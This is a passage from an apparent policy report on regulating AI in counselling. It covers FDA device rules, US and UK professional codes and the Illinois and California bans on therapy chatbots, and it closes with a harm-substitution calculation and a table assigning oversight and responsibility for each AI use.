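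This route is expensive, so companies have an incentive to avoid it by making only vague wellness claims. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed its closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The exception in SB 903 would therefore have covered no conversational bots at first, unless the FDA had authorised one by the time the law took effect.

American law has a separate exemption for counsellors' tools. Software that supports a health professional's decision is not a device if, among other conditions, she can review the basis for its recommendation herself and does not have to rely mainly on it. CAIA's links from extracted facts to passages in the client's email would help to meet this condition. A bare label of "high risk" would not, because the counsellor could not tell where it came from. The exemption also assumes that she has time to check, which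 she may not have if a service gives her too many chats.

In the UK, Limbic Access gained Class IIa medical device certification in 2023, although it screens clients rather than treating them. Simulated clients are generally not regulated as medical devices because they don't diagnose or treat patients.

### What professional bodies can require

A law like the one in Illinois depends on a licensing system. UK counsellors need no licence, so Parliament would have to create one before it could restrict therapy to licensed counsellors. Until then, it would be strange to ban a company's software from doing what an untrained person may lawfully do for money. Professional codes bind the counsellors who sign up to them, but not the companies that make bots.

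BACP's duties of competence, confidentiality, consent and supervision still cover much of how counsellors use AI tools. A member who pastes a client's message into a personal chatbot account probably breaches confidentiality, even if the answer is good. A member who sends AI drafts she cannot evaluate is working beyond her competence. If she regrets accepting a tool's suggestion, supervision is the natural place to discuss it, but her supervisor can only ask about the tool if they know she uses it.

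In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to tell clients about AI and obtain consent, protect clients' data, check outputs for errors and bias, and make clinical decisions themselves. In a separate advisory in November 2025, the association warned the public not to substitute chatbots and wellness apps for care from a qualified professional.

For bots, a professional code mainly governs the counsellor who recommends one. She should know whether it has been tested on people like her client and what it does in a crisis. For simulators, educators are responsible for judging whether a trainee is fit to practise, and they can't leave that judgement to a score. Codes apply most strongly to counsellors' tools, because an identifiable member can be held to account. She can lose her membership over a message that a model wrote, but the company behind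 the model isn't a member and can't be disciplined in this way.

### Whether bans protect clients

The case for a ban starts from licensing. A state that forbids untrained people to offer psychotherapy needs a good reason to let a company sell the same service from a machine that nobody has examined. Joy Alafia, who heads California's association of marriage and family therapists, argued in a statement from Senator Padilla's office that AI can miss emotional cues, worsen psychosis or offer validation in place of guidance. Padilla, who wrote SB 903, said in another release from his office that AI can be a professional's tool but "it cannot be the professional itself".

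IDFPR cited a news report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional recovering addict. The failure is shocking, but one case doesn't show how often bots give such advice, and models have improved since. The department also wanted to protect the jobs of Illinois's behavioural health workers. That is a legitimate political aim, but it is no reason for a client on a long waiting list to go without help.

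Opponents of SB 903 focused on access. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned of a "clinician bottleneck" when staff are already scarce (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Both represent businesses with an interest in the outcome, but the shortage they describe is real. Requiring a professional to approve each message also removes most of a bot's advantage late at night, when few professionals are working.

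The harder objection is that people who lose access to a therapy bot may turn to a chatbot that makes no therapeutic claims. Whether a ban then reduces harm depends on how many people switch and how dangerous the replacement is. If s is the share of users who switch, a ban reduces the harm done by chatbots only when:

s × (harm rate of the replacement) < (harm rate of the banned bot)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a therapy bot seriously harms one user in 1,000 and a general chatbot harms three. The ban then reduces harm only if fewer than a third of the bot's users switch to the chatbot. If half of 10,000 users switch and the rest stop using AI, the number harmed rises from 10 to 15, and those who stop lose any benefit the bot gave them.

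If a banned product causes harm more often than the chatbot people use instead, the ban reduces harm even if everyone switches. This is quite possible for some products. In tests by Liao and colleagues, companion apps, including a "Therapist" character, behaved harmfully about three times as often as general-purpose chatbots. Moving people from such an app to ChatGPT might make them safer, but moving them from a carefully monitored clinical bot might not. Nobody has measured the rates of serious harm to real users, or how people in Illinois changed their behaviour after the ban, so the evidence does not yet settle whether the ban reduces harm.

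A ban on false credentials is easier to defend than a ban on the service, because no client benefits from believing that a program holds a licence. Crisis procedures and disclosure should apply to any chatbot that people can be expected to use for emotional support, however it is advertised. For bots that claim to treat people, the vetoed California bill had a better approach than Illinois. It would have kept them from treating clients alone until an independent regulator had accepted evidence that they are safe and effective. This would delay access to a useful bot, but it would give its maker a reason to prove that it is useful.

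### Oversight and responsibility for each use

The law sets only a minimum, since a service can comply with Utah's disclosure rules and still have nobody available to answer an alarm. The arrangements below combine legal duties with what studies have found about errors. A service would have to drop any use that its state or country forbids, such as a distress flag for licensed counsellors in Illinois.

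| Use | Acceptable purpose | Oversight | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot for self-help or treatment | Adults with mild or moderate symptoms; treatment claims only with a regulator's authorisation | Staff review all alarms and a random sample of other conversations; the operator reports serious incidents | The operator, and the developer for faults it knew about or should have found |
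| Bot in contact with someone at acute risk | Keeping her in contact while a human takes over | A trained person on duty at all hours, with regular tests of the transfer | The operator |
| Simulated client for practice | Basic skills, in addition to supervised work with real clients | A trainer reviews some sessions and checks the personas for stereotypes | The training institution |
| Simulated client for assessment | Evidence for a human examiner | The examiner decides the mark and the student can appeal | The institution, with the developer responsible for the scoring system |
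| Notes and summaries | Records that the client knows about and can refuse | The counsellor corrects each one before filing it | The counsellor, and the service for data security |
| Risk flags | A prompt to ask about danger | The counsellor reads every message, and the service measures missed cases | The counsellor for her response, and the service for the alarm threshold |
| Drafted replies | Optional help with wording, with the client's agreement | The counsellor has time to reject each draft, and the service audits unedited ones | The counsellor for the message, and the service for her caseload |
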